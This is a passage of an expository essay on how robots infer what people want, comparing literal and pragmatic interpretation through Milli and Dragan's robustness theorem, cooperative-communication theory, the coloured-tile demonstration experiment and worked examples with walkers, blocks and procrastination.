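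The result depends on her choosing reliably. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, placing a block at the side raises the probability of the squat shape from the same 25 per cent to about 86 per cent. With β = 1, it rises to only 40 per cent, and the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape too.

The person's preference between the moves also depends on the imagined robot making mistakes. If it never made any, it would build the tall shape after either move, and she would have no reason to prefer one. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, her preference shrinks towards zero, so she has to choose more and more precisely for her move to remain a clear signal.

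Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible solution under two conditions. Each goal must have signalling actions that no other goal shares, and signalling must not leave the signaller worse off. The walker in the park meets the second condition if both routes suit her equally well, but not if the lawn is muddy. Where the conditions hold, the time needed to find the solution grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions for each player. In an experiment, they calculate both robots' posteriors for the block task over a range of priors and values of β. The results confirm the algebra, but no people took part.

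### Is a pragmatic robot more responsive?

Milli and Dragan questioned pragmatic robots because such robots depend on whether the person is really teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot, however accurate its model, responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the outcome.

The block example supports part of this. With a prior below 1/3, the literal robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does, whereas the pragmatic robot builds the squat shape after one move and the tall shape after the other. This follows from the robots' policies, so it holds whatever the person has in mind. Anyone who learns which move leads to which shape can therefore get either one from the pragmatic robot.

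But a robot can respond to a person's actions without doing what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give no result for a pragmatic robot working with a literal person, but the block example is small enough to work one out. The table shows how often each pair builds the right shape if people want the squat shape 25 per cent of the time, in line with the robot's prior, and never make mistakes.

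| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 62.5% |
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |

A literal person who wants the tall shape puts her block at the side half the time. When she does, the pragmatic robot takes it as a request for the squat shape and completes that shape. It is more responsive than the literal robot but less successful, because it responds to a message she didn't send. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also claim that pragmatic strategies reduce overconfidence, but in this case the pragmatic robot is completely certain and wrong. Their results show that people who know the code have more control, but not that an inaccurate model is harmless.

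### Sharing a code and knowing what the robot believes

There may also be more than one code. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red button and a blue button who wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing red for the red object is the obvious code, but pressing red for the blue object would work equally well if both sides expected it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start their reasoning from the literal human, which is a natural starting point for both sides. This determines which code to use only if the person starts there too.

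Yun and colleagues show that a reasonable model can mispredict the signals people send. In their data, 21 students played a game with five coloured shapes on a grid. The student knew which shape was the target and could send a one-word clue, such as "circle", to a partner who would walk to it. In some rounds, a barrier made another circle hard for the partner to reach, leaving the target as the only circle on the partner's side. Students sent the clue "circle" in 91.4 per cent of these rounds. A version of Rational Speech Acts, a standard model of pragmatic inference, never sent it, so a robot using this model would expect the wrong clues. The model's listener still treated the circle behind the barrier as an equally likely meaning, while the students seem to have assumed that each partner would take care of the shapes nearer to them.

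Even with a shared code, the teacher has to know what the robot currently believes. Suppose the walker thinks the robot already knows the grass is fine. She sees no need to demonstrate it and takes the pavement because it is drier. A pragmatic robot that is still unsure will conclude that the grass is off limits. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person can work out the robot's beliefs from its behaviour, and treat any errors she makes in doing so as part of the randomness in her choices.

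Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), object that people can't read a robot's beliefs directly, so they model the person's estimate of them separately. The simulated person uses a method called a particle filter, keeping 100 guesses about the robot's probabilities. After each step, she updates every guess as the robot would update its own beliefs. She then gives more weight to the guesses that make the robot's latest action likely, and draws a new set of 100 in proportion to the weights. She chooses her next action based on this estimate, not the robot's actual beliefs.

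The model is less complete on the robot's side. To interpret her action correctly, the robot would need to know her estimate of its beliefs, which it can't observe. The algorithm substitutes the robot's actual beliefs, on the grounds that the two will eventually agree. Until they do, the robot interprets her action as though she knew exactly what it believed, which is the assumption Li and colleagues set out to remove.

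They compared the method with three others in a cooking task and a grid task, again with simulated people. The method earned the most reward in the larger cooking tasks. However, the person's estimate took longer to catch up with the robot's beliefs than most real people would keep trying. It took about 80 steps with β = 10, 140 with β = 5 and 260 with β = 1, and it never settled with β = 0.5.

An accurate estimate of the robot's beliefs also didn't guarantee that those beliefs were right. The person's estimate matched the robot's beliefs more closely with β = 10 than with β = 5, yet the robot ended up less sure of her true preference. Li and colleagues suggest that a highly rational person may take fewer actions that teach the robot. It can learn her preference only from actions she would be less likely to take if she wanted something else.

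## When the literal interpretation is safer

A pragmatic robot can misread people who aren't teaching, and a literal robot learns less from teachers than it could. Milli and Dragan compared these mistakes and proved that, under certain assumptions, a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well on any task as a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching.

### The ranking and its proof

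H0 is the literal human's policy and H1 is the pedagogic human's. R0 is the literal robot's policy and R1 is the pragmatic robot's. U(H, R) is the payoff a human and a robot share, averaged over what the human might want. This payoff can be the total reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference.

The proof needs two definitions. A best response to a human policy H is a robot policy that no other robot policy beats when the human follows H:

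U(H, BR(H)) ≥ U(H, R) for every robot policy R

An improving response is a weaker requirement, and it applies to the human. Faced with the literal robot, she has to do at least as well as she would by acting literally:

U(IR(R0), R0) ≥ U(H0, R0)

Milli and Dragan assume that R0 is a best response to H0, that H1 is an improving response to R0, and that R1 is a best response to H1. The robot must therefore respond perfectly to the human it expects. The human can be as irrational as she likes, as long as her attempt at teaching doesn't leave the pair worse off. The proof takes one line for each inequality:

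1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to the teacher and R0 is one of the policies it had to beat.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because the teacher improves on literal behaviour when she is dealing with the literal robot.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to the literal human and R1 is one of the policies it had to beat.

Joined together, they give the theorem:

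U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The first and last inequalities show only that, for a given kind of person, the robot built for that kind does best. The middle inequality explains why one mistake is worse than the other. A literal robot working with a teacher has the wrong model of her, but her teaching makes its job easier. A pragmatic robot working with a literal person also has the wrong model, and it gets no such help.

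### Four losses in the park

Suppose the teacher in the park always crosses the grass when it is fine, as in Milli and Dragan's own version. The robot starts from an even prior and watches one crossing. Its loss is (1 − p)², where p is the probability it gives to the truth, so if p is 2/3, the loss is 1/9. A robot minimizes its average loss by reporting its true posterior, so Bayesian inference is a best response.

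| Person and robot | Loss if grass is fine | Loss if grass is off limits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, pragmatic robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, literal robot | 0 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| Literal person, literal robot | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Literal person, pragmatic robot | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The 2/9 arises because the literal walker takes the pavement half the time when the grass is fine. When that happens, the literal robot gives "fine" a probability of 1/3, for a loss of 4/9, while the pragmatic robot gives it zero, for a loss of 1.

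A robot that had watched no one and kept its even prior would also lose 1/4, so the pragmatic robot's overconfidence cancels out the benefit of watching the literal walker.

The ranking holds on average, but not for every preference the person might have. If the grass is off limits, the pragmatic robot loses nothing and the literal robot loses 1/9, whether or not the walker is teaching.

The result also depends on how the designer measures success. In their experiments, Milli and Dragan scored each robot on its single most probable guess. By that measure, the two robots in the park tie, which is consistent with the theorem. Both guess "off limits" after a crossing on the pavement and "fine" after one on the grass, so both are always right with the teacher and right three times in four with the literal walker.

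### When the payoff isn't shared

The proof can combine its three inequalities only because the robot and the human are improving the same quantity. Suppose instead that the walker likes having the lawn to herself, so she keeps to the pavement whenever the robot is watching. The literal robot's average loss rises to 5/18. A robot built for this walker would learn nothing from seeing her on the pavement and would lose 1/4. If it met a literal walker instead, and took any crossing of the grass as proof that the grass was fine, it would lose 3/16. Treating a secretive walker as literal is therefore now a worse mistake than treating a literal walker as secretive, which reverses the earlier order.

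A household robot's goals may largely match its owner's, but many people whose behaviour a system learns from have interests of their own. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that communication is easiest when interests coincide completely, and that mixed-motive settings are common.

### When the robot's response isn't the best one

A best response requires the right prior as well as the right model of the person. Suppose both robots start from an even prior, but only one lawn in ten is open to walkers. The literal robot now loses 0.10 on average with the teacher, and the pragmatic robot loses 0.05 on average with the literal walker. The pragmatic robot loses less because it is quick to conclude that the grass is off limits, which is usually true in these parks.

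The literal robot's model of the literal human can also be wrong. One of the four walkers introduced earlier takes the short cut nine times in ten when it is allowed. She behaves much more like the teacher than like the indifferent walker the literal robot expects, even though she isn't teaching anyone. The literal robot loses 7/90 with her, or about 0.08, and the pragmatic robot loses 0.05. Each robot's loss depends on how closely her behaviour matches its model, so her motive matters only through its effect on her behaviour.

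A more basic failure occurs when the true reward function isn't among the candidates. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied robots that learn from people physically correcting their movements. They point out that even a robot that tracks its uncertainty can fail in this case, because it considers which candidate is right but not whether any of them is. Neither a literal nor a pragmatic robot can then be relied on to give a best response, and the theorem doesn't establish which does better.

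### When teaching doesn't help

The premise about the teacher requires her to improve on literal behaviour for the literal robot in particular. The walker who takes the drier pavement because she thinks the robot already knows the grass is fine causes the same loss of 5/18 as the secretive walker, even though she shares the robot's goal.

The showing model doesn't guarantee an improvement. Suppose the park also has 100 pointless detours that people almost never take, and that are equally unlikely whether or not the grass is off limits. After seeing one, the literal robot would still give a probability of 1/2 to the grass being off limits. At α = 1, when the grass is fine, crossing it has a weight of 1 and the detours have a combined weight of 50, so the teacher takes a detour about 97 per cent of the time. The literal robot then learns almost nothing, and its loss rises from 1/6 to nearly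 1/4. A larger α solves the problem, since at α = 10 the combined weight of the detours is only about 0.1.

Milli and Dragan note that the proof works for any two neighbouring levels of reasoning, so the theorem isn't specific to literal behaviour. A robot that expects a teacher is therefore more robust, in the same sense, than one that expects a teacher who knows she is dealing with a pragmatic robot. The proof doesn't extend to levels further apart, because someone who adapts her teaching to a pragmatic robot improves her results with that robot but may worsen them with a literal one.

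### Choosing a robot without knowing the person

Milli and Dragan compare the two mismatched pairs, but a designer can choose only the robot, not the person. Milli and Dragan suggest that a literal robot may be the safer choice, but they don't work through the designer's decision. The derivation below starts from their ranking but is not theirs.

If safety means having the better worst case, the literal robot is safer. Both robots do worse with the literal human, where the payoff is U(H0, R0) for the literal robot and U(H0, R1) for the pragmatic one. By the theorem, U(H0, R0) is at least as high as U(H0, R1) in any game that meets the premises. The worst-case comparison also assumes that the person is one of the two types.

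Regret is another standard. It measures how much a robot loses by not being the one designed for the person it meets. The literal robot's regret with a teacher is

a = U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)

and the pragmatic robot's regret with a literal person is

b = U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)

Each robot has no regret with the person it was designed for. The theorem guarantees that neither a nor b is negative, but it doesn't establish which is larger.

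A designer who can estimate the probability p that the person is teaching may prefer to compare expected payoffs. On average, the literal robot gives up p × a and the pragmatic robot gives up (1 − p) × b. The literal robot is therefore better when

p < b / (a + b)

In the park, the literal robot gives up a = 1/18 with a teacher, and the pragmatic robot gives up b = 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 with a literal person, so the literal robot is better if the chance that the person is teaching is below 3/5. In a game with payoffs of 1, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, in the theorem's order, a is 0.4 and b is only 0.05, so the literal robot is better only if that chance is below 1/9.

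Those payoffs are invented, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block task has a milder form of the same pattern. Its four pairs have success rates of 100, 75, 75 and 62.5 per cent, which satisfy the theorem, with the middle two tied.

| | Park | Block task | Invented payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot's worst case | loss of 1/6 | 75% success | 0.55 |
| Pragmatic robot's worst case | loss of 1/4 | 62.5% success | 0.50 |
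| Literal robot's regret with a teacher | 1/18 | 25 points | 0.40 |
| Pragmatic robot's regret with a literal person | 1/12 | 12.5 points | 0.05 |
| Literal robot has the better expected payoff if the chance of teaching is below | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The literal robot has the better worst case in every column, but it has lower regret only in the park. In the block task, the limit on literal inference keeps it from ever building the squat shape. It counts as safer there only if the designer worries more about misreading people who aren't teaching than about ignoring people who are teaching.

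The worst-case argument is also less cautious than it sounds, because it assumes whichever of two types of person gives the worse result but still averages over what each might want. The theorem sets no minimum on the literal robot's advantage. In the invented game, choosing the literal robot for its worst case gains 0.05 with a literal person and loses 0.4 with a teacher.

The choice between the literal and the pragmatic robot matters most when the robot has to act after seeing very little. Suppose each robot watches three crossings in the park and accepts any crossing of the grass as proof that walking on it is fine. The literal robot's regret with the teacher then falls from 1/18 to 1/162, and the pragmatic robot's regret with the literal walker falls from 1/12 to 1/144.

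### How far a cooperating pair can disagree

If pragmatic interpretation failed whenever the two sides' assumptions differed slightly, there would be a strong case against it even without the theorem. Patrick Shafto, one of the psychologists behind the model of teaching by example, has studied with several colleagues how much disagreement it can tolerate. Their results assume that the person is teaching and that the learner knows it, so they apply to the top-ranked pairing in Milli and Dragan's ranking, a teacher with a pragmatic robot, and not to cases where the person is literal.

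*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from a table with a row for each thing the teacher could show and a column for each thing she could mean. In the park, the rows are "pavement" and "grass", the columns are "fine" and "off limits", and the entries are the literal walker's probabilities. With even priors, rescaling each row to add up to one gives the learner's inferences, and rescaling each column the same way gives the teacher's choices. Repeating the two steps until the numbers stop changing, a procedure known as Sinkhorn scaling, takes each side's reasoning about the other to its limit.

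Wang and colleagues prove that if the teacher and learner have different tables or priors, and the rescaling settles for both, the gap between their plans shrinks to zero as the disagreement does. If every entry in the table is positive, the plans also change smoothly, so a teacher and learner who discover a disagreement can use the slope to correct their plans approximately without redoing the whole calculation. In simulations, this shortcut worked very well for errors in the table but only modestly for errors in the priors.

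Continuity doesn't determine how small a disagreement has to be. Suppose that in the teacher's table nobody ever walks on forbidden grass, while in the learner's table one walker in a hundred does. The teacher crosses the grass whenever walking on it is allowed, and only then. If the learner used the teacher's table, one crossing would make it certain that walking is allowed. Using its own table, it gives this a probability of only 91 per cent. If the learner's figure is one walker in ten thousand, the probability is still only 99 per cent.

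A literal learner's conclusions would barely change. With the one-in-a-hundred table, its probability for "off limits" falls from 66.7 to 66.4 per cent after a crossing on the pavement. The pragmatic learner is more sensitive to the disagreement, but it still learns more with this teacher, at 91 per cent against the literal learner's average of 82 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also compared full Sinkhorn scaling with a single round of reasoning, using random tables with 100 rows and 100 columns. They raised 3 per cent of the entries in one side's table by increasing amounts, then measured how often the learner would infer what the teacher meant. The learner's accuracy held up better with full scaling. They class the models of Ho, Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and their respective colleagues as single-round approximations, so the pragmatic robots that researchers have built may be more fragile than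 the theory suggests. However, both sides in these simulations reason to the same depth, which a robot can't assume when it deals with a person.

Disagreements between the two sides do the most damage when both strongly favour the clearest signal. Wang and colleagues represent the strength of this preference with a parameter λ (lambda), which plays much the same role as α in the showing model. As λ grows, each meaning tends to get its own signal. If a small disagreement then leads the two sides to pair signals with meanings differently, they will misunderstand each other completely. In simulations with λ between 0.1 and 40, disagreements did more damage as λ rose.

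Expecting weaker teaching also reduces the robot's regret when the person isn't teaching at all. In the park, the pragmatic robot has a regret of 1/12 because it expects a teacher who always picks the clearest action. If it expects a teacher with α = 1, its regret with the literal walker is only 1/75.

### Lessons that go on for longer

A teacher can often give several examples and adjust each one to what the learner has understood so far. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) analyses this case, assuming that there are at least as many possible examples as hypotheses, that the hypotheses are distinguishable and that every entry in the table is positive. The teacher and learner must also have the same table, apart from rescaling, and the teacher must know the learner's prior. Under these conditions, the probability the learner gives to the true hypothesis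 approaches one as the teacher gives more examples, provided it didn't start at zero.

In their simulations, a learner who expected teaching and had a cooperative teacher usually learned faster than a literal Bayesian learner whose examples were drawn at random from the original table. The cooperative pair had the faster long-run rate, averaged over hypotheses, in every one of 100 million random square tables with more than 17 rows. Each learner was right about how its examples were chosen, so the result measures the benefit of cooperation but not the harm from wrongly assuming it.

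A teacher's mistake about the learner's prior can leave the learner permanently wrong. The teacher keeps track of what she thinks the learner believes. Once she thinks it has learned the truth, her method has her choose examples at random, because she thinks there is nothing left to teach. But the learner may not have learned the truth yet, and it still treats these random examples as carefully chosen. Wang, Wang and Shafto prove that a learner given random examples in this way will eventually become certain of a hypothesis, but it may be the wrong one. An ordinary Bayesian learner, by contrast, reaches the truth from any prior that gives every hypothesis some probability, as long as it gets enough examples from the source it expects.

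From simulations with three and four hypotheses, they conjecture a limit on the damage. Let ε (epsilon) be the size of the teacher's error about the learner's prior, and let q be the probability she thinks the learner gives to the truth at the start. If the two sides have the same table, the conjecture is that the learner's eventual chance of reaching the truth is greater than

1 − ε / q

With two equally likely hypotheses and an error of 0.05, the conjectured minimum success rate is 90 per cent. With eight equally likely hypotheses, as in the coloured-tile experiment, the same error gives 60 per cent, and with 20 or more there is no guarantee. The conjecture is unproved. When the learner's table was changed instead of its prior, the success rate fell slowly for some changes and quickly for others of the same size.

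## What happened with real teachers

The theorem assumes that a pragmatic learner responds perfectly to the teacher it expects, but real teachers may behave differently. To see how much this matters, Milli and Dragan ran a literal and a pragmatic learner on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. The Do group had only carried out the task, while the Show group also had to show a partner which colours were safe.

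### Testing the four pairs on the tile data

The experiment had two groups of 29 people. Each person gave one demonstration for each of the eight reward functions, for a total of 464 demonstrations. Both learners started with a probability of 1/8 for each reward function and updated these probabilities after every step. Milli and Dragan took the most probable reward function at the end as the learner's guess, and measured accuracy as the share of guesses that were correct.

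This measure is demanding because a guess counts as correct only if it gets all three colours right. A random guess would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time. A learner that judged each colour correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right in 73 per cent of cases.

The literal learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational person who was only doing the task. For the pragmatic learner, Milli and Dragan used a model of teaching from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The teacher in this model plans step by step, and each step earns her a bonus if it moves a literal learner's beliefs towards the truth:

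r′ = r + κ(b_after − b_before)

Here r is the ordinary reward for the step, and the two b terms are the probabilities that a literal learner would give to the true reward function before and after the step. The parameter κ (kappa) measures how much the teacher cares about teaching. If κ is 20, a step that raises the learner's probability for the truth from 1/8 to 1/4 earns a bonus of 2.5 points, which more than offsets the 2 points lost on a dangerous tile. If κ is 10, the bonus is 1.25 points, which is too small to offset the loss. Apart from discounting, the bonuses add up to κ times the net change in that probability, so she gains nothing by undoing a lesson and teaching it again.

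This model seemed to describe the teachers well. Ho and colleagues found that it explained the Show group's paths significantly better than ordinary planning did for seven of the eight reward functions, compared with only one for the Do group. Milli and Dragan also reused that study's parameter values, which Ho and colleagues had chosen to make simulated paths resemble these same human demonstrations. Reusing these values should, if anything, have helped the pragmatic learner.

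### The order that real people produced

| Person and learner | Rank in the theorem | Rank with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching, pragmatic | 1 | 2 |
| Teaching, literal | 2 | 1 |
| Only doing the task, literal | 3 | 3 |
| Only doing the task, pragmatic | 4 | 4 |

As the theorem predicts, interpreting the Do group as teachers was a worse mistake than interpreting the Show group literally, and the difference was statistically significant. Surprisingly, the literal learner was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach.

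That second difference was not significant, so it doesn't establish that literal interpretation works better with teachers. But the pragmatic learner should have had an advantage here, and it had none. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better. So the problem was that the people in the Show group didn't teach the way the model assumed.

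Only the first inequality in the proof failed. It requires the pragmatic learner to be a best response to the teacher, which was true for the simulated teacher but not for the real ones. The observed order still agreed with the other two inequalities, because teaching helped the literal learner, and the literal learner did better than the pragmatic one with people who weren't teaching.

If the literal learner has no regret with real teachers, it is the better choice for a designer, however likely people are to teach. Milli and Dragan say their results favour a literal robot for both kinds of people, but this conclusion relies on a difference that could be due to chance.

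### Teachers who are sometimes literal

Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people in the Show group were sometimes literal. By the theorem, both of the literal learner's results fall between the pragmatic learner's best and worst results, so a change in how much people teach should affect the literal learner less.

Milli and Dragan tested this in two ways. The simpler test assumes that each person in the Show group either taught throughout or didn't teach at all. They checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the Do group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the Show group. They then simulated a population in which 70 per cent of people taught and the rest were literal. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while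 the literal learner's hardly changed.

These rounded figures imply that the pragmatic learner was right nearly every time with simulated teachers and about two-thirds of the time with simulated literal people. The 70 per cent is an estimate from a group of about 30, so the true share of teachers could plausibly be from 52 to 83 per cent. That would put the pragmatic learner's accuracy between about 84 and 94 per cent.

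The other test allows each person to switch between teaching and literal behaviour, following the pedagogic model with some probability at each step and the literal model otherwise. For the Show group as a whole, the best-fitting probability was 0.5, but even a probability of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either model alone.

A likely reason is that a single unexpected step can ruin a model's fit. If the literal model gives a step a probability of one in a billion, the whole path becomes almost impossible under that model. But if the pedagogic model gives the same step a probability of one in ten, a mixture that uses the pedagogic model only 1 per cent of the time still gives it about one in a thousand. The improvement shows that neither model alone allows for everything people did, but it is weaker evidence that people alternate between the two.

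The pragmatic learner was still 97 per cent accurate when every simulated person taught on half of her steps. Its accuracy fell to 90 per cent when Milli and Dragan gave each simulated person the probability of teaching that best fitted a real participant. The individual estimates tended to cluster around two values, so an average of 0.5 hid large differences between people. Someone who teaches on half of her steps probably gives a clear signal at some point in each demonstration, but someone who rarely teaches may never give one.

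### The part that remains unexplained

An accuracy of 90 per cent would still have put the pragmatic learner ahead of the literal one, so occasional literal behaviour explains only part of the result. People must also have departed from the model in some other way. Milli and Dragan regard this as the best reason to prefer the literal learner, since it performed better under a difference that nobody had anticipated. But one unidentified difference in one experiment is limited evidence about how either learner would perform under others.

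The parameter values suggest a possible explanation that has little to do with teaching. In Ho and colleagues' 2018 simulations, the literal observer assumed a temperature of 3, while the temperature for the teacher was 1. A higher temperature means more random choices. If two moves are equally good except that one loses 2 points on a dangerous tile, the safe move is about twice as likely as the dangerous one at a temperature of 3, and about seven times as likely at a temperature of 1.

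If Milli and Dragan's learners also had these settings, the literal learner treated each step as weaker evidence than the pedagogic learner did, and could recover more easily from an unexpected one. Its robustness might have come partly from assuming that people are careless, and not only from interpreting them literally. Giving both learners the same temperature would help separate the two effects.

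The teachers also expected another person to watch them, whereas the teacher in the model adapts each step to a Bayesian algorithm whose beliefs she knows exactly. A person may repeat a step for emphasis, or pause on a colour to draw attention to it, without working out how that would change the probabilities the algorithm assigns to eight reward functions.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring wants

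Giving the pragmatic learner a more realistic model of people did not improve its accuracy. Milli and Dragan tried using the step-by-step mixture for inference because it fitted the Show group much better than the pedagogic model did.

Milli and Dragan explain this by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy in a behaviour model. Predictive accuracy is how well it predicts actions when the reward function is known. Inferential accuracy is how well it recovers the reward function when the actions are known. A learner needs inferential accuracy, and they prove with a small example that improving one kind can worsen the other.

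The example has two reward functions, A and B, and three actions, here called left, middle and right. The data consist of nine actions, three by people with reward function A and six by people with B. The two models differ only in their predictions for B.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions observed under A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability under A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Actions observed under B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
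| Probability under B, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability under B, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the product of the probabilities that a model gives to the nine actions, given the true reward function each time:

- Model 1: (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033
- Model 2: (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008

Model 1's likelihood is four times as high, so it is the better predictor.

The inferential likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to the true reward function after seeing each action. With an even prior, both models identify A with certainty from a move to the left and B with certainty from a move to the right. Only the three middle actions make a difference. Under model 1, the middle action is equally likely for A and B, so the learner gives the truth a probability of 1/2 each time. Under model 2, the middle action leaves A with a probability of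 1/3 and B with 2/3. This gives:

- Model 1: (1/2)³ = 1/8 = 0.125
- Model 2: (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

Model 2 is worse at predicting the actions but better at inferring the reward function. Milli and Dragan print the last result as (1/3)(2/3)³, which is about 0.099 and would reverse their conclusion. Their data contain only two middle actions under B, so the exponent should be 2, and their conclusion holds.

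Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly but does worse at inference here because the learner's prior is wrong. The learner starts by treating A and B as equally likely, although B accounts for six of the nine cases. Model 2's mistake about B happens to cancel out the mistake in the prior. If the learner starts with 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, model 1 scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 scores 16/125 (0.128), so model 1 is better at both prediction and inference.

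This mechanism can't explain the tile result. Each participant demonstrated all eight reward functions once, so the learners' even prior was correct.

A model can also give good predictions and bad inferences when the prior is right. Suppose the walker in the park whistles on 99 crossings out of 100, whether or not the grass is off limits. One model has the right probabilities for her route but treats her whistling as a coin toss. Another has the right probability for her whistling but treats her route as a coin toss. The second model predicts better, giving her crossings a geometric mean probability of 0.47, compared with 0.35 for the first. Yet it can't be used to infer whether the grass is off limits, because it treats her route as unrelated to that.

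Something similar may have happened with the tiles. Much of each path consists of steps towards the yellow goal, which people take whatever the colours mean. Predicting these steps more accurately improves a model's fit, but the steps reveal little about which colours are safe.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Long-term plans can greatly widen the gap between how well a model predicts people's behaviour and how well it captures their goals. Suppose someone works at a dull task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys dull work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her real goal but wrongly predicts that she will take two days off is correct on only 98. A designer who selects the model with the better predictions will choose the one that is wrong about why she works.

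The mistake matters when her circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the model that assumes she enjoys the work predicts that she will ignore it. An assistant using that model might even find extra dull work for her. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, since a hundred similar projects would contain 9,900 dull days and only 100 days on which she reached a goal.

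Milli and Dragan suggest choosing a behaviour model for its inferential accuracy instead. They note that this is harder to calculate, because the probability of the true reward function given an action also depends on how likely that action is under every other candidate. The tile experiment has only eight candidates, but a realistic task may have far too many to check.

### A different result from the same demonstrations

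In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues also ran a literal and a pragmatic observer model on the tile demonstrations and measured the average probability each assigned to the correct answer for a colour. They report that the general pattern matched the judgements of human observers, who learned a little more when they interpreted the demonstrations as communication. Pragmatic interpretation seemed to help slightly on this measure.

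The choice of measure could explain some of the disagreement. Suppose a colour is safe, and a cautious learner gives this a probability of 0.55 after each of two demonstrations, while a bolder learner gives it 0.95 after one and 0.45 after the other. The cautious learner's best guess is right both times and the bolder learner's only once, but the bolder learner has the higher average probability, 0.70 compared with 0.55. A pragmatic learner tends to draw stronger conclusions, so it could do better on average probability and worse on best guesses.

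The human observers' judgments are also evidence about pragmatic interpretation. Ho and colleagues assigned four new people to each of the 464 demonstrations and told two of them that the demonstrator "knows that you are watching" and was trying to show which colours were safe. Telling observers this had the small benefit described earlier, equivalent to an increase from 80 to about 82 per cent correct. Watching someone from the Show group instead of the Do group had a larger benefit, equivalent to an increase from 80 to about 86 per cent.

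If people interpreted behaviour as the pragmatic learner does, this instruction should have helped them interpret the Show group and misled them about the Do group. Ho and colleagues found no sign of such a difference (p = 0.52), though the test may have been too weak to detect a small one. Human observers may adjust their conclusions less than the pragmatic learner does. The other observers also knew they were watching a demonstration from a partner, so some may have assumed the partner was teaching.

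Worryingly, telling observers that they were seeing a message raised their confidence by 3.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, about as much as watching a Show demonstration did (3.3 points), even though it improved their accuracy much less.

### How far the tile result generalises

The evidence is strongest for the claim that a pragmatic learner does badly with people who aren't teaching. The theorem predicts this, and the difference between the two mismatched pairs was significant. The claim that a literal learner is at least as good with real teachers is much less certain. It is based on a difference that wasn't significant, measured with 29 people, one small grid and one set of parameter values. A different measure also seems to favour the pragmatic model.

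The task may also have been too easy to show what pragmatic interpretation can add. With only three colours to learn about, a path that visits the safe ones and avoids the others is informative even to a literal learner. In a cooking pilot with real people by Malik and colleagues, the pragmatic robot had a clear advantage only when there were five possible recipes. Those participants could also watch the robot respond and adjust what they did next, whereas the demonstrators in the tile experiment got no feedback and so couldn't correct a misunderstanding. Neither study is large enough to show whether interaction or the number of possibilities matters more.

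Results from artificial teachers don't settle the question either. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) trained programs to act as both teachers and learners. The score was the learner's accuracy in inferring goals multiplied by its accuracy in reaching them. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary teacher and a literal learner scored 0.15, while a pedagogic teacher and a pragmatic learner scored 0.62. But this comparison changes the teacher and the learner together. The experiment is also closer to Milli and Dragan's simulations than to their test with people, and the pragmatic learner did better in those simulations too.

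A pragmatic learner would be less risky if it could notice that someone was literal and change its interpretation, but evidence from spoken or written instructions suggests that this is difficult. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) compared how people and three language models interpreted incomplete instructions from a pragmatic speaker and a literal one. When feedback suggested that a pragmatic reading of the literal speaker's instructions was probably wrong, Claude still chose that reading 92.4 per cent of the time, GPT 79 per cent and Gemini 70 per cent. Some people also kept to the pragmatic reading but became less confident in it, while others began to vary their interpretations at random.

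## How large an error a wrong behaviour model causes

People misjudge risks, forget things and put off work they care about. A learner whose behaviour model doesn't allow for this can misread them as badly as one that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher.

Suppose someone has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes a day, the tedium is worth −1 point to her, and each day's delay carries a tiny penalty. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day if finishing it was worth more than 1 point to her, and otherwise would never write it. This person values finishing it at 4 points, but she writes it on day nine.

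Her behaviour makes sense if she is a hyperbolic discounter, someone for whom a day's delay matters much more when it starts now than when it starts later. Suppose she divides the value of anything by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and the reward comes two days after the work. Working today is then worth 4/3 − 1 = 0.33 to her, and working tomorrow is worth 4/4 − 1/2 = 0.5, so each day she puts the work off until the next. On the last day she can't put it off any longer, and she works because 0.33 is more than the zero she would get from not working.

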